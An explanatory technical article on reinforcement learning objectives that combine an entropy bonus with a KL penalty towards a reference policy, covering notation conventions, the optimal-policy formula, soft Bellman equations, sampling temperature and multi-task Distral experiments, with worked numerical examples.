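# Entropy regularisation with a reference policy: how the two weights work and what they change

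## What are entropy, a reference policy and the distance between policies?

Entropy regularisation with a reference policy is a technique for training systems that learn to make decisions. Ordinarily, such systems are trained to earn as much reward as possible. This technique adds to the reward a bonus for acting unpredictably and a penalty for acting differently from an existing pattern of behaviour, the reference. Researchers apply it to simulated robots, programs that play board games and large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots.

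One common reason for regularisation is that training on reward alone narrows behaviour too fast. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026), a study of chess-playing networks, describes how this happens. Policy-gradient training, a standard method that raises the probability of actions that turned out well, keeps favouring whichever move currently looks best. Once another move's probability has fallen to zero, the program never plays it again, so no later reward can raise that probability.

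The whole objective fits on one line:

maximise E[r] + αH(π) − βKL(π‖π_ref)

E[r] is the average reward. H(π) is the entropy of the policy π, a measure of how spread out its choices are. KL(π‖π_ref) measures how far π has moved from the reference policy π_ref. The designer picks the entropy weight α and the reference weight β. The two added terms overlap because the KL penalty already contains an entropy term, and this overlap causes much of the confusion about α.

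### States, policies and action values

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by acting and receiving numerical rewards. At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Ota, Osa and colleagues, 2026) applies this to board games, where the state is the position and the action is a move. The reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, and every move before the last earns 0.

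A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. Since the reward in a board game arrives only at the end, judging a single move requires the action value Q(s, a), which is the average total reward from taking action a in state s and then following the policy. Action values let us treat a move in the middle of a long game as a single decision with its own payoff, so the formula above carries over with Q in place of r. Q must also account for future penalties, so *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (Schulman, Chen and Abbeel, 2017) subtracts from it the KL penalties that the agent will incur at later steps.

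For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of one. Treating the whole reply as one action is equally valid, and the probability of that action is the product of the token probabilities.

For example, suppose a program has four legal moves, A, B, C and D, with values 0.2, 0.6, 0 and 0. The reference policy plays A half the time, B a quarter of the time, and C and D an eighth of the time each, so its average value is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.25. A policy that always plays B has an average value of 0.6, the highest possible.

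### Entropy, cross-entropy and KL divergence

All three quantities are averages of logarithms. If a policy gives an action probability p, then −log p is a natural measure of how surprising the action is: zero when p is 1, and larger the rarer the action. (Logarithms here are natural ones, so −log of one half is 0.693.)

Entropy is the average surprise of a policy's actions by its own probabilities:

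H(π) = −Σ π(a) log π(a)

The policy that always plays B has entropy 0. A coin flip between A and B has entropy 0.693, and the reference has entropy 1.213. The uniform policy, which plays all four moves equally often, has entropy log 4 = 1.386, the maximum for four actions. Entropy depends only on the probabilities, so a coin flip between C and D, the two worthless moves, also has entropy 0.693.

Cross-entropy keeps the average under π but takes the surprise from the reference:

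H(π, π_ref) = −Σ π(a) log π_ref(a)

For the coin flip between A and B, the cross-entropy is half of 0.693 plus half of 1.386, or 1.040. For the coin flip between C and D it is 2.079, because the reference seldom plays either. Cross-entropy is low when π chooses moves that are likely under the reference. It is not a distance, because a different policy can have a lower cross-entropy than the reference itself. Always playing A gives 0.693, while the reference gives 1.213. Minimising cross-entropy alone would therefore produce a policy that always plays the reference's most likely move.

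KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, repairs this. It is the average under π of the log of the ratio between the two policies:

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(a) log [π(a)/π_ref(a)]

For the coin flip between A and B, move A contributes nothing because both policies play it half the time. Move B contributes 0.5 × log 2, so the divergence is about 0.347. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical.

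The table puts four policies side by side and adds the full objective for α = 0.1 and β = 0.3.

| Policy | Average reward | Entropy | Cross-entropy | KL from reference | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 0.600 | 0 | 1.386 | 1.386 | 0.184 |
| A or B, half each | 0.400 | 0.693 | 1.040 | 0.347 | 0.365 |
| The reference | 0.250 | 1.213 | 1.213 | 0 | 0.371 |
| Uniform | 0.200 | 1.386 | 1.560 | 0.173 | 0.287 |

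The policy with the highest reward has the lowest score. With these weights, the reference policy scores slightly higher than the coin flip, even though it earns less reward. The optimal policy, which is not one of these four, scores about 0.437, plays B a little over half the time and uses all four moves.

### The entropy inside the KL penalty

In every row of the table, the KL divergence equals the cross-entropy minus the entropy. This holds in general, because the log of a ratio is a difference of logs:

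KL(π‖π_ref) = H(π, π_ref) − H(π)

Textbook treatments state the identity in passing, as Taricco (2026) does in *Entropy Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a review of the field. Multiplying the identity by −β turns the penalty into βH(π) − βH(π, π_ref). Training with a KL penalty of weight β therefore already includes an entropy bonus of weight β, even if the code has no separate term for it. Setting α to zero removes only the entropy bonus added on top of that.

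*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) separates the KL penalty into a cross-entropy term, which steers the policy towards outputs that are likely under the reference, and an entropy term, which keeps the outputs varied. An earlier paper on chatbots, *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), splits the penalty in the same way for each action. The log-probability under the reference biases the model towards realistic replies, and the negative log-probability under the policy itself acts like an entropy bonus.

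### Two ways of printing the same objective

Because of the identity, authors can write one objective in two forms, and they do. The separate-bonus form is the one above, an entropy bonus added to an intact KL penalty. Ota and colleagues use it with the same letters, α and β. *Cautious Policy Programming* (2021) has it with τ for the entropy weight and σ for the KL weight. The split form breaks the KL penalty into its parts and gives each part a weight of its own:

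maximise E[r] + (α + β)H(π) − βH(π, π_ref)

In the split form, the entropy weight is α + β and the cross-entropy weight is β. For the coin flip between A and B, this gives 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.693 − 0.3 × 1.040 = 0.365, which matches the table. Teh, Bapst and colleagues (2017) give both forms on consecutive lines in their paper on *Distral*, a method for learning several tasks at once.

Papers that use the split form also tend to call their entropy weight α, as Slocum and colleagues do. They point out that ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a language model trains on a reward learned from people's judgments, is the special case where their α equals β. A reader used to the separate-bonus form could easily think that an α of 0.1 with a β of 0.1 means a sizeable extra entropy bonus, but in the split form those values give no extra bonus.

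In *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization*, Omura, Fujita and Kataoka (2024) use the product αβ as the entropy weight instead of adding a separate entropy bonus. Their α is therefore a pure number, and α = 1 gives the plain KL penalty. They recommend values of α below 1, which make the entropy weight negative in the separate-bonus form. Training with these values removes some of the randomness that the KL penalty would otherwise supply.

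| Work | Weights as printed | Entropy weight α, separate-bonus form | Reference weight β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ota and colleagues | α on entropy, β on KL | α | β |
| *Cautious Policy Programming* | τ on entropy, σ on KL | τ | σ |
| Teh and colleagues, first line | c_Ent on entropy, c_KL on KL | c_Ent | c_KL |
| Slocum and colleagues | α on entropy, β on cross-entropy | α − β | β |
| Omura and colleagues | αβ on entropy, β on cross-entropy | β(α − 1) | β |

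In their second line, Teh and colleagues use α differently again, for the KL term's share of the total regularisation, c_KL/(c_KL + c_Ent).

### An entropy bonus as a pull towards the uniform policy

The entropy bonus can itself be rewritten as a KL penalty. Take the uniform policy as the reference. Every action then has the same surprise, the log of the number of actions, so the cross-entropy is that constant whatever π does, and the identity becomes

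H(π) = log(number of actions) − KL(π‖uniform)

For the coin flip between A and B, the KL divergence from the uniform policy is the maximum entropy minus the coin flip's own entropy, 1.386 − 0.693 = 0.693. Raising a policy's entropy therefore lowers its KL divergence from the uniform policy by the same amount. So Schulman and colleagues write only a KL penalty, and they recover the standard entropy bonus by making the reference uniform.

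The constant does not affect which policy is best in a single decision, but it can over many steps. If a game always offers four moves and α is 0.1, an entropy bonus counted as reward adds as much as 0.139 for each extra move, so it slightly favours long games. A KL penalty towards the uniform policy never adds reward, so it does not have this effect. The two are interchangeable only when the number of steps and the number of available actions do not depend on how the agent plays, or when discounting an endless sequence of steps turns the constants into one fixed sum.

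The full objective therefore pulls the policy towards the uniform policy with strength α and towards π_ref with strength β. The uniform policy may not be a good target. Galashov, Jayakumar and colleagues (2019), in *Information Asymmetry in KL-Regularized RL*, find the reasons for encouraging randomness sensible but the choice of a uniform target less obvious, especially when there are many possible actions. Miłosz and colleagues raise the same objection for chess, where most legal moves are ones that no strong player would consider. The problem is worse in language, where a uniform policy over tokens produces gibberish.

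### Why the order of the two policies matters

KL divergence is not symmetric. The objective uses KL(π‖π_ref), known as the reverse KL, which puts the learning policy first. Swapping the arguments gives the forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π). KL divergence averages over the first policy, so the order determines which mistakes are penalised heavily.

The coin flip between A and B has a reverse KL from the reference of only 0.347, even though it never chooses C or D, because the reverse KL averages over the policy's own actions. The forward KL averages over the reference's actions, a quarter of which are C or D. The policy gives those actions zero probability, so the forward KL is infinite. Neural networks do not output exact zeros, so their forward KL stays finite. If C and D each have a probability of 0.1% and A and B split the rest evenly, the forward KL is about 1.04 and the reverse KL is about 0.33.

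The reverse KL is large in the opposite case, when π plays a move that the reference almost never plays. The ratio inside the logarithm is then huge, and if the reference gives the move probability zero, the penalty is infinite. A reverse penalty therefore keeps the policy to moves the reference plays, but adds little penalty for dropping some of them. That suits a designer who trusts the reference more than the reward. It is less suitable for keeping every promising option available, so Miłosz and colleagues replaced the entropy bonus with a forward KL towards a frozen copy of their starting network. In their tests, the forward version had the highest playing strength, though it was statistically tied with a reverse version. The reverse version's play was about twice as concentrated, and it lost the hardest puzzle solutions.

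Results in other domains differ. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports that reverse KL did better when training a small language model (1.7 billion parameters) on mathematics, and suggests that forward KL kept entropy higher than was useful. This result comes from one model, and the chess result is nearly even, so neither establishes which direction is better in general.

The reverse direction is also more convenient to estimate. It needs samples from π, which reinforcement learning already generates, while the forward direction needs samples from the reference policy, as *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) notes.

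Many authors call the reverse KL "mode-seeking" because minimising it tends to produce a distribution that settles on one peak of the reference and ignores the others. This doesn't always happen. When Omura and colleagues fitted a single bell curve to a reference with two peaks by minimising the reverse KL, the curve straddled both peaks and put plenty of probability in the valley between them. This can happen because, as the identity shows, the reverse KL includes an entropy bonus, which is larger for a wider curve. When they cut the weight on the entropy part to 0.6, the curve moved onto one peak.

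### Fixed and moving references

A fixed reference policy stays the same throughout training. In RLHF, it is typically the language model after supervised training on example answers, just before reinforcement learning begins. The KL penalty therefore starts at zero and measures how far the current policy has moved from that starting model.

A moving reference is the learner's own recent policy. Ota and colleagues train board-game programs by penalising the gap between the new policy and the current one, which serves as the reference at each update. The penalty then limits how far the policy moves in each update but not how far it moves over many updates, which changes the long-run effect of β. The definitions and the identity hold for both kinds of reference, because π_ref is just a list of probabilities at any single update.

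## Which policy is optimal, and what does each weight change in it?

For a fixed reference and a single decision, exactly one policy maximises the objective, provided that α + β is positive. Its formula is short:

π*(a) = π_ref(a)^w exp(r(a)/T) / Z

To find the optimal policy, we raise each action's reference probability π_ref(a) to the power w, multiply by exp(r(a)/T), and divide by Z. Here w = β/(α + β) is the reference exponent, r(a) is the action's reward, and T = α + β is the total temperature. Z is the sum of π_ref(a)^w exp(r(a)/T) over all actions, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

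In the four-move game with α = 0.1 and β = 0.3, T is 0.4 and w is 0.75. The formula then gives a policy that plays A 33% of the time, B 53%, and C and D 7% each.

### Deriving the formula

Writing out the entropy and the KL divergence as sums turns the whole objective into one average under π:

Σ π(a) [r(a) + β log π_ref(a) − T log π(a)]

The reward and the reference enter only through r(a) + β log π_ref(a), which we can call the adjusted reward of the action. Dividing it by T gives r(a)/T + w log π_ref(a), which is the logarithm of π_ref(a)^w exp(r(a)/T). The adjusted reward therefore equals T log π*(a) + T log Z. Substituting this back gives

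E[r] + αH(π) − βKL(π‖π_ref) = T log Z − T KL(π‖π*)

Z does not depend on π, so only the last term varies with the policy. That divergence reaches its minimum, zero, only at π = π*, so the objective is highest there and equals T log Z. In the four-move game, this maximum is 0.437.

Schulman and colleagues prove the case with a single KL penalty in this way, and Ota and colleagues obtain the formula for both weights. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) argues that the optimum is unique because entropy is strictly concave, which means that a blend of two different policies has more entropy than the average of their entropies. Two different policies therefore can't tie for best, since a blend of them would beat both. The same paper interprets the optimum for α = 0 as a form of Bayesian updating, with the reference as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. In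 this interpretation, a positive α gives less weight to both the prior and the evidence.

When there are only a handful of actions, a program can compute π* directly. Ota and colleagues' program does this at every position during training. It picks its moves from the computed policy, and its network then learns to imitate that policy. For a language model, Z is a sum over every possible reply, which *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) describes as infeasible to compute. Training therefore has to approach π* indirectly, and many of the usual algorithms optimise only an approximation of the objective, so a trained model may fall short of π*.

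### The tempered reference

α appears in both T and w, so the two weights do not act on separate parts of the formula. We can see what α does by rewriting the objective with a single penalty.

Raising the reference to the power w and rescaling gives the tempered reference, π_w(a) = π_ref(a)^w / C, where C is the sum of π_ref(a)^w over the actions. Now take a KL penalty of weight T towards π_w and expand it, using the fact that T times w is β:

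T KL(π‖π_w) = −T H(π) − β Σ π(a) log π_ref(a) + T log C

The sum with its minus sign is β times the cross-entropy, so apart from the constant T log C, the right-hand side is the split form of the regularisation with its signs reversed. Therefore

αH(π) − βKL(π‖π_ref) = −T KL(π‖π_w) + T log C

Since C does not depend on π, the two-term objective has the same optimal policy as reward maximisation with a single KL penalty of weight α + β towards the tempered reference. Adding an entropy bonus therefore flattens the reference and strengthens the penalty for deviating from it, which weakens the effect of the reward.

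Wang and colleagues state this equivalence as a corollary, although they start from a reward that includes the output's log-probability under the reference. Their α is the exponent w, and their β is 1/T. The equivalence also shows that the two pulls balance at the tempered reference, which is a geometric average of the uniform policy, with weight 1 − w, and π_ref, with weight w.

### An example with three actions

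Suppose a language model can answer a mathematics question in three ways. Its reference policy guesses 70% of the time, uses algebra 25% of the time and draws a diagram 5% of the time. Guessing earns a reward of 0 and the other two methods earn 1, so the reference policy's average reward is 0.30.

| α | β | T | w | Guess | Algebra | Diagram | Average reward | Algebra ÷ diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
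| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.76 | 5.0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.54 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.70 | 2.2 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 2.2 |

Algebra and diagrams earn the same reward, but the reference policy favours algebra by five to one. With α = 0, the optimal policy keeps that ratio whatever the value of β. Doubling β from 0.5 to 1 cuts the average reward from 0.76 to 0.54 and leaves the ratio at 5. A designer with only a KL penalty can therefore set how strongly the model favours higher reward, but cannot make it choose more evenly between two equally good methods. With both weights, the designer can adjust each separately. For example, moving (α, β) from (0, 0.5) to (0.25, 0.25) keeps T at 0.5 and lowers the ratio to the square root of 5, about 2.2.

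Comparing any two actions shows why, because Z cancels:

log [π*(a)/π*(b)] = w log [π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)] + [r(a) − r(b)]/T

Between actions with equal rewards, only w matters. Between actions that the reference finds equally likely, only T matters.

The table also separates the entropy bonus's two effects, raising the temperature and flattening the reference. Raising α from 0 to 0.5 while β stays at 0.5 lowers the average reward from 0.76 to 0.70. If this had only doubled the temperature, the reward would have fallen to 0.54. Flattening the reference recovered most of that loss because the reference's favourite action earns no reward. If guessing had earned 1 and the other two methods 0, flattening would have hurt. Moving from (0, 0.5) to (0.25, 0.25), which flattens the reference without changing the temperature, would then have cut the average reward from about 0.95 to 0.90.

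### What α cannot change while β stays fixed

The formula has another form, which is easy to miss. Since w/β = 1/T, the optimal policy is proportional to the exponential of the adjusted reward divided by T:

π*(a) ∝ exp([r(a) + β log π_ref(a)]/T)

The adjusted reward contains β but not α, so as long as T is positive, α doesn't change how the actions rank by probability. It only spreads the probabilities out. The optimum with both weights is the KL-only optimum for the same β, raised to the power w and rescaled. Taking square roots of 0.24, 0.63 and 0.13 and rescaling gives 0.30, 0.48 and 0.22, the third row of the table. Slocum and colleagues derive this relation for language models and describe the effect as a global temperature on top of the ordinary policy.

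An action becomes more likely than one the reference policy favours when its extra reward exceeds β times the log of the ratio of their reference probabilities. The reference policy is 14 times as likely to guess as to draw a diagram, and log 14 is 2.64. At β = 0.5, the diagram would need an extra reward of more than 1.32 to overtake the guess. Its extra reward is only 1, so no entropy bonus, however large, will put it ahead. Lowering β to 0.25 halves the required gap to 0.66, which is why the diagram overtakes the guess in the last row.

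### Extreme and negative weights

When α is 0, w is 1 and T is β. The formula becomes the reference multiplied by exp(r/β), the standard result for training with a KL penalty. When β is 0 and α is positive, the reference drops out of the formula and the policy is proportional to exp(r/α). In the example, setting α to 0.5 with no KL penalty gives guessing a probability of 6% and each of the other methods 47%.

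The reward has little effect on the optimal policy when either weight is large. The policy approaches the uniform one if α grows while β stays fixed, the reference if β grows while α stays fixed, and the tempered reference if both grow in a fixed ratio.

Small weights leave almost all the probability on the actions with the highest reward, but their relative size still determines how tied actions share that probability. With α = 0 and β close to zero, the model uses algebra 83% of the time and diagrams 17%. With equal weights close to zero, the split is 69 to 31, and with β = 0 and α close to zero, it is even. "Almost no regularisation" can therefore describe noticeably different policies. If both weights are exactly zero, any mixture of algebra and diagrams is optimal.

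A negative α penalises entropy. As long as it is smaller in size than β, T stays positive and the formula still holds, but w is above 1, which makes the tempered reference sharper than the original. With α = −0.25 and β = 0.5, T is 0.25 and w is 2. The model then uses algebra about 84% of the time, guesses 12% and draws diagrams 3%, and the ratio of algebra to diagrams rises from 5 to 25. Omura and colleagues recommend this region. The α in their paper is 1/w, so setting it to 0.5 squares the reference probabilities.

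A negative entropy weight can also arise without anyone choosing one. In *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, Tomihari and Sato (2026) study a model whose only reward is the log-probability that its starting version, π_ref, gives to the reply. They train it with an ordinary KL penalty towards π_ref, with weight b. The average reward is −H(π) − KL(π‖π_ref), so in the notation used here the model trains with no outside reward, α = −1 and β = b + 1. This gives T = b and w = 1 + 1/b, which matches the exponent that Tomihari and Sato derive. Because w is greater than 1, rewarding the model for confidence in this way sharpens the reference.

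If α is negative enough that T is zero or less, the formula fails, and the best policy always takes the action with the highest adjusted reward.

### Multiplying the rewards

Multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect on the optimal policy as dividing both weights by that constant. This changes T relative to the rewards but leaves w unchanged. If algebra and diagrams earned 2 instead of 1, weights of (0.5, 0.5) would produce the last row of the table instead of the third.

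Schulman and colleagues remark that rescaling the rewards can eliminate the temperature from their objective, which has one weight. With two weights, rescaling can always set T to 1, but w remains a separate choice. Because rewards can be rescaled, an entropy weight of 0.01 means little until one knows how large they are. Adding a constant to every reward does not change the optimal policy in a single decision, since Z absorbs the constant.

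### Actions with zero reference probability

If the reference policy gives an action zero probability, so does the optimal policy, for every positive β. This follows from the formula because zero to any positive power is zero. It also follows from the objective, because any policy that takes the action with positive probability has an infinite KL penalty. Neither a finite reward nor the entropy bonus, which is at most α log n for n actions, can offset that penalty.

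For this reason, the proof in *Controllable Molecular Generative Foundation Models* (2026) takes the maximum only over policies whose actions the reference can also take. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL-regularised optimum gives every action nonzero probability, but the proof has to assume that the reference does too. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) makes a similar point about a training method whose target is a frozen reference reweighted by exponentiated reward. Such a target can preserve or reweight the kinds of output already in the reference, but it cannot add new ones, even if the reference is tempered.

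The optimal policy treats exact zeros in the reference differently from very small probabilities. If the reference gives an action a probability of one in a trillion, the action keeps that factor when w = 1. The factor rises to one in a million when w = 0.5 and to 0.76 when w = 0.01, which is only a small reduction. An exact zero stays at zero in all three cases, and the action becomes available only when β is zero. The entropy bonus can therefore make unlikely actions more probable when the reference is a neural network with no exact zeros in its output. If the reference was built by counting moves in past games, the bonus has no effect on moves that nobody played.

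### Decisions with many steps

In a longer task the action value Q takes the place of the reward, and a program has to work it out from later steps. Bellman equations, a basic tool of reinforcement learning, express the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it. Teh and colleagues give the version with both regularisers. In the notation used here it reads:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

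V(s) = T log Σ π_ref(a|s)^w exp(Q(s, a)/T)

π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s)^w exp([Q(s, a) − V(s)]/T)

The sum runs over the actions available in s, and s′ is the next state. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. V is zero once the task has ended.

These equations apply the one-decision result to each state, with Q in place of the reward. V(s) is T log Z, the highest value the objective can reach from state s. It includes the current step's entropy bonus and KL penalty, which Q(s, a) leaves out. A program can work backwards from the last decision, where Q is just the reward, using V at each decision to compute Q for the one before.

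Practitioners call the equations "soft" because the middle line uses the logarithm of a sum where an ordinary Bellman equation takes the largest Q as the value of a state. The logarithm of the sum approaches that maximum as T goes to zero.

The soft value can exceed any available reward. When the mathematics question is the final decision and both weights are 0.5, its V is 1.03, which is an average reward of 0.70 plus an entropy bonus of 0.52 minus a KL penalty of 0.19. A state with a single available action and a certain reward of 1 has a V of exactly 1. The agent therefore values the mathematics question more, even though its average reward is lower. With α = 0 and β = 1, the mathematics question has a V of only 0.42.

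The constant T log C from the tempered-reference equivalence doesn't affect the optimal policy in a single decision, but it can over many steps, because C depends on the state and an agent can steer towards states where C is large. For positive α, those are the states where the reference is undecided. Replacing the two terms with one penalty towards the tempered reference can therefore change the optimal policy over many steps, unless the designer adds T log C(s) to the reward at each step.

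### Why the entropies of single steps add up

With no discounting, the entropy bonuses at each step add up to the entropy of whole sequences, so they encourage more than small, local variations.

For example, a model might write two-token replies that begin with "Yes" 40% of the time and "No" 60% of the time. It always follows "Yes" with a full stop. It follows "No" with a full stop 70% of the time and an exclamation mark 30% of the time. The three possible replies, "Yes.", "No." and "No!", have probabilities 0.40, 0.42 and 0.18, and the entropy of their distribution is 1.04.

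The entropy of the first token is 0.673. After "Yes" the entropy is zero, and after "No" it is 0.611. Since the model writes "No" 60% of the time, the second token contributes 0.6 × 0.611 = 0.367 on average, and the total is again 1.04. The two calculations agree because the probability of a reply is the product of its token probabilities, so its surprise is the sum of the token surprises. Averaging each token's surprise over the model's own replies gives the expected entropy at that step. If the average were taken over data in which "No" came up only half the time, the sum would no longer be the entropy of the model's replies. KL divergences add up over steps in the same way.

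The optimal policy has a matching property. In text, the next state is simply the old text plus the new token, so nothing random happens between actions. If we multiply the optimal probabilities along a reply, without discounting, each V in the middle cancels and leaves

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^w exp(R(y)/T)

where y is the whole reply and R(y) its total reward. This is the one-decision formula again, with the reply as the action. For a plain entropy bonus it gives what Cohen, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Maximum Entropy Diverse Exploration*, describe as the goal of the maximum-entropy framework, a policy that gives each trajectory a probability proportional to its exponentiated total reward. In a game with dice, the cancellation generally fails, because the agent chooses its moves but not the rolls.

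All of this assumes that training credits each choice with the entropy it makes possible later. Some algorithms, such as A3C, usually encourage entropy only at the current step. Teh and colleagues tried both versions of A3C in early experiments and found no significant difference, though in theory the two have different optima.

### Sampling temperature is a different operation

Changing the sampling temperature makes a language model more or less random without retraining it. The sampler raises each next-token distribution to the power 1/temperature and rescales it. The entropy weight also raises probabilities to a power, but its effect is different because the optimal policy applies that power to whole replies rather than to each next token.

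The table applies each operation to the two-token model, once to flatten it (power 0.5) and once to sharpen it (power 2).

| Reply | Original | Whole reply, power 0.5 | Each token, power 0.5 | Whole reply, power 2 | Each token, power 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes." | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| "No." | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| "No!" | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

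Flattening the distribution over whole replies keeps them in their original order of likelihood. Flattening token by token makes "Yes." more likely than "No.", although "No." was originally more likely. This happens because "Yes" has only one possible continuation, whose probability stays the same at a higher temperature, while after "No" some probability shifts from the full stop to the exclamation mark. Slocum and colleagues describe the preserved ordering as an important advantage of the sequence-level method. In their experiments, its text stayed readable at settings where token-level temperature produced gibberish.

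*Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a short general proof. Rescaling at every token divides a reply's probability by a product of normalisers, one per step, while rescaling whole replies divides it by a single number. The two agree only if the product is the same for every possible reply, which is rare. In the example with power 0.5, the normaliser for the second token is 1 after "Yes" and √0.7 + √0.3 = 1.38 after "No".

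Another way to see the difference comes from Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, who call the belief that the two are equivalent a common misconception. When the power applies to whole replies, the weight of a first token is a sum of powers, here 0.42^w + 0.18^w for "No". Token by token, it is the power of a sum, (0.42 + 0.18)^w. With w above 1, the sum of powers favours tokens that lead to a few very likely continuations over tokens that lead to many unlikely ones. (The probabilities in Karan and Du's own illustration add up to 0.90 instead of 1, but their proof does not depend on it.)

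Tomihari and Sato work out the exact size of the gap. For two candidate tokens a and b, whole-reply tempering changes the odds of a over b, relative to token-level tempering, by the factor

exp((1 − w)[H_w(after a) − H_w(after b)])

H_w is the Rényi entropy of the possible continuations, a generalisation of ordinary entropy defined as log(Σ p^w) / (1 − w). The result is stated for w above 1, where the factor lowers the odds of tokens with many possible continuations. The same algebra holds for w between 0 and 1, the range that a positive entropy weight produces, but there the factor raises those odds. In the example, it multiplies the odds of "No" over "Yes" by 1.38 when flattening (w below 1) and by 0.58 when sharpening (w above 1).

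The soft Bellman equations already contain this factor as exp(V/T). With no reward, V after "No" is T log(0.7^w + 0.3^w), so exp(V/T) is 1.38 for w = 0.5. Leaving out V gives token-level temperature. At the last token, V is zero because nothing follows, so applying the temperature to each token or to the whole reply has the same effect. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) also finds this when it splits the whole-reply distribution into low-temperature sampling and a correction for the future.

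Sampling the whole-reply version from a finished model takes extra computation at each use to make the correction. Karan and Du use a sampler that repeatedly picks a random position in the text, rewrites everything from there on, and accepts or rejects the new version according to how likely each version is. Tomihari and Sato show that no adjustment based only on the next-token probabilities can reproduce the distribution in general, because how spread out the continuations are can't be determined from those probabilities. Training with an entropy weight moves the extra computation into training. To the extent that the model reaches the optimum, its ordinary next-token probabilities already include the correction.

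## Why use both terms instead of one?

Used alone, an entropy bonus encourages all actions equally, even useless ones, and a KL penalty reproduces the reference policy's mistakes along with its good choices. The benefit of using both depends mostly on where the reference comes from.

### Sharing behaviour between tasks

Teh and colleagues designed Distral for training on several related tasks at once. An agent that has learned to walk down a corridor in one maze ought to learn the next maze faster. In practice, training one network on every task often makes learning worse, because updates from different tasks interfere and one task can dominate the rest. Distral gives each task its own policy and links the policies through a shared one, which acts as the reference for all of them. For a single decision, the objective is the sum over tasks of

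E[r_i] + αH(π_i) − βKL(π_i‖π_0)

where r_i is the reward in task i, π_i is that task's policy and π_0 is the shared policy. Training adjusts all of the policies, including π_0. The simplest version alternates between two steps:

1. Hold π_0 fixed and improve each task's policy. Every task is now a separate problem with a fixed reference, and the soft Bellman equations solve it.
2. Hold the task policies fixed and refit π_0. Only the cross-entropy depends on π_0, so this is supervised learning, in which the shared policy learns to predict what the task policies do. The best fit in each state is an average of the task policies, weighted by how often each one visits that state.

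With large networks, Teh and colleagues update everything together by gradient ascent, which they expect to be faster than alternating.

The method adds an entropy bonus because a reference that follows the policies can stop restraining them. With one task, updating the reference π_0 copies the task policy into it, so the KL penalty falls to zero. Repeated rounds then lead to a policy that always takes the action that looks best. With several tasks, an easy task can pull the other tasks' policies toward its own through the shared reference.

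For example, suppose two tasks both begin with a choice between a left and a right door. In the first task, the left door earns 1 and the right door earns 0. In the second, the reward is far behind the right door and the agent hasn't found it yet, so both doors appear to earn 0. The tasks come up equally often, all policies start out uniform, and β is 0.5. Without an entropy bonus, the first task's policy shifts towards the left door, and the shared policy partly follows. The second task's policy copies the shared policy because it has found no reward to learn from. The shared policy chooses the right door 3.5% of the time after five rounds and 0.2% after ten. With an entropy bonus of weight α = 0.5, that figure settles at 29%, and the second task's policy chooses the right door 39% of the time.

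The experiments give clearer support for sharing than for the entropy bonus. Teh and colleagues first used the KL penalty alone, in a small grid world with two rooms joined by a corridor. Distral learned faster there than agents trained separately, and its shared policy learned to keep moving in the same direction along the corridor. They then compared four versions of Distral with three baseline versions of A3C, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, on three sets of 3D tasks: eight mazes, four navigation tasks and eight games of laser tag.

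In the mazes, all four versions of Distral learned faster and finished higher than every baseline. The versions with only a KL penalty learned faster than those with both terms but finished lower, which Teh and colleagues attribute to too little exploration late in training. In laser tag, where the tasks differed most, the KL-only versions again levelled off early, and Distral did not significantly beat A3C agents trained separately on each task.

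However, the comparison doesn't isolate the entropy bonus. All versions drew T from the same three values, but the KL-only versions put all of T into β, while the others split it equally between α and β. At any given T, the versions with an entropy bonus therefore had half the reference weight of the KL-only versions, and the weaker pull towards the shared policy could account for some of their higher final scores. The shared policy also performed worse on its own in the versions with the bonus, probably because the task policies could move further away from it.

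In *Distill Knowledge in Multi-task Reinforcement Learning with Optimal-Transport Regularization*, Le and Ta (2023) independently tested Distral on three grid worlds, with settings that amount to α = β = 0.1. The separately trained agents used for comparison also had an entropy weight of 0.1, so the main difference was the shared reference. The shared reference helped in a map where every agent had to pass through the same long corridor, and made little difference in a maze where the goals called for conflicting behaviour. It also helped in a pair of disconnected mazes, where the tasks shared almost nothing except the need to avoid walls. The amount of shared behaviour therefore does not reliably predict how much Distral will help.

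### Learned references and large action spaces

A reference policy is more useful when there are many possible actions. Suppose a simulated body has 20 joints with three settings each, which gives about 3.5 billion combinations, and only one combination is any good. With an entropy bonus alone, the policy gives that combination half the probability only when its reward is 22α higher than the others'. With a KL penalty alone, if the reference already chooses that combination 1% of the time, its reward only has to be 4.6β higher.

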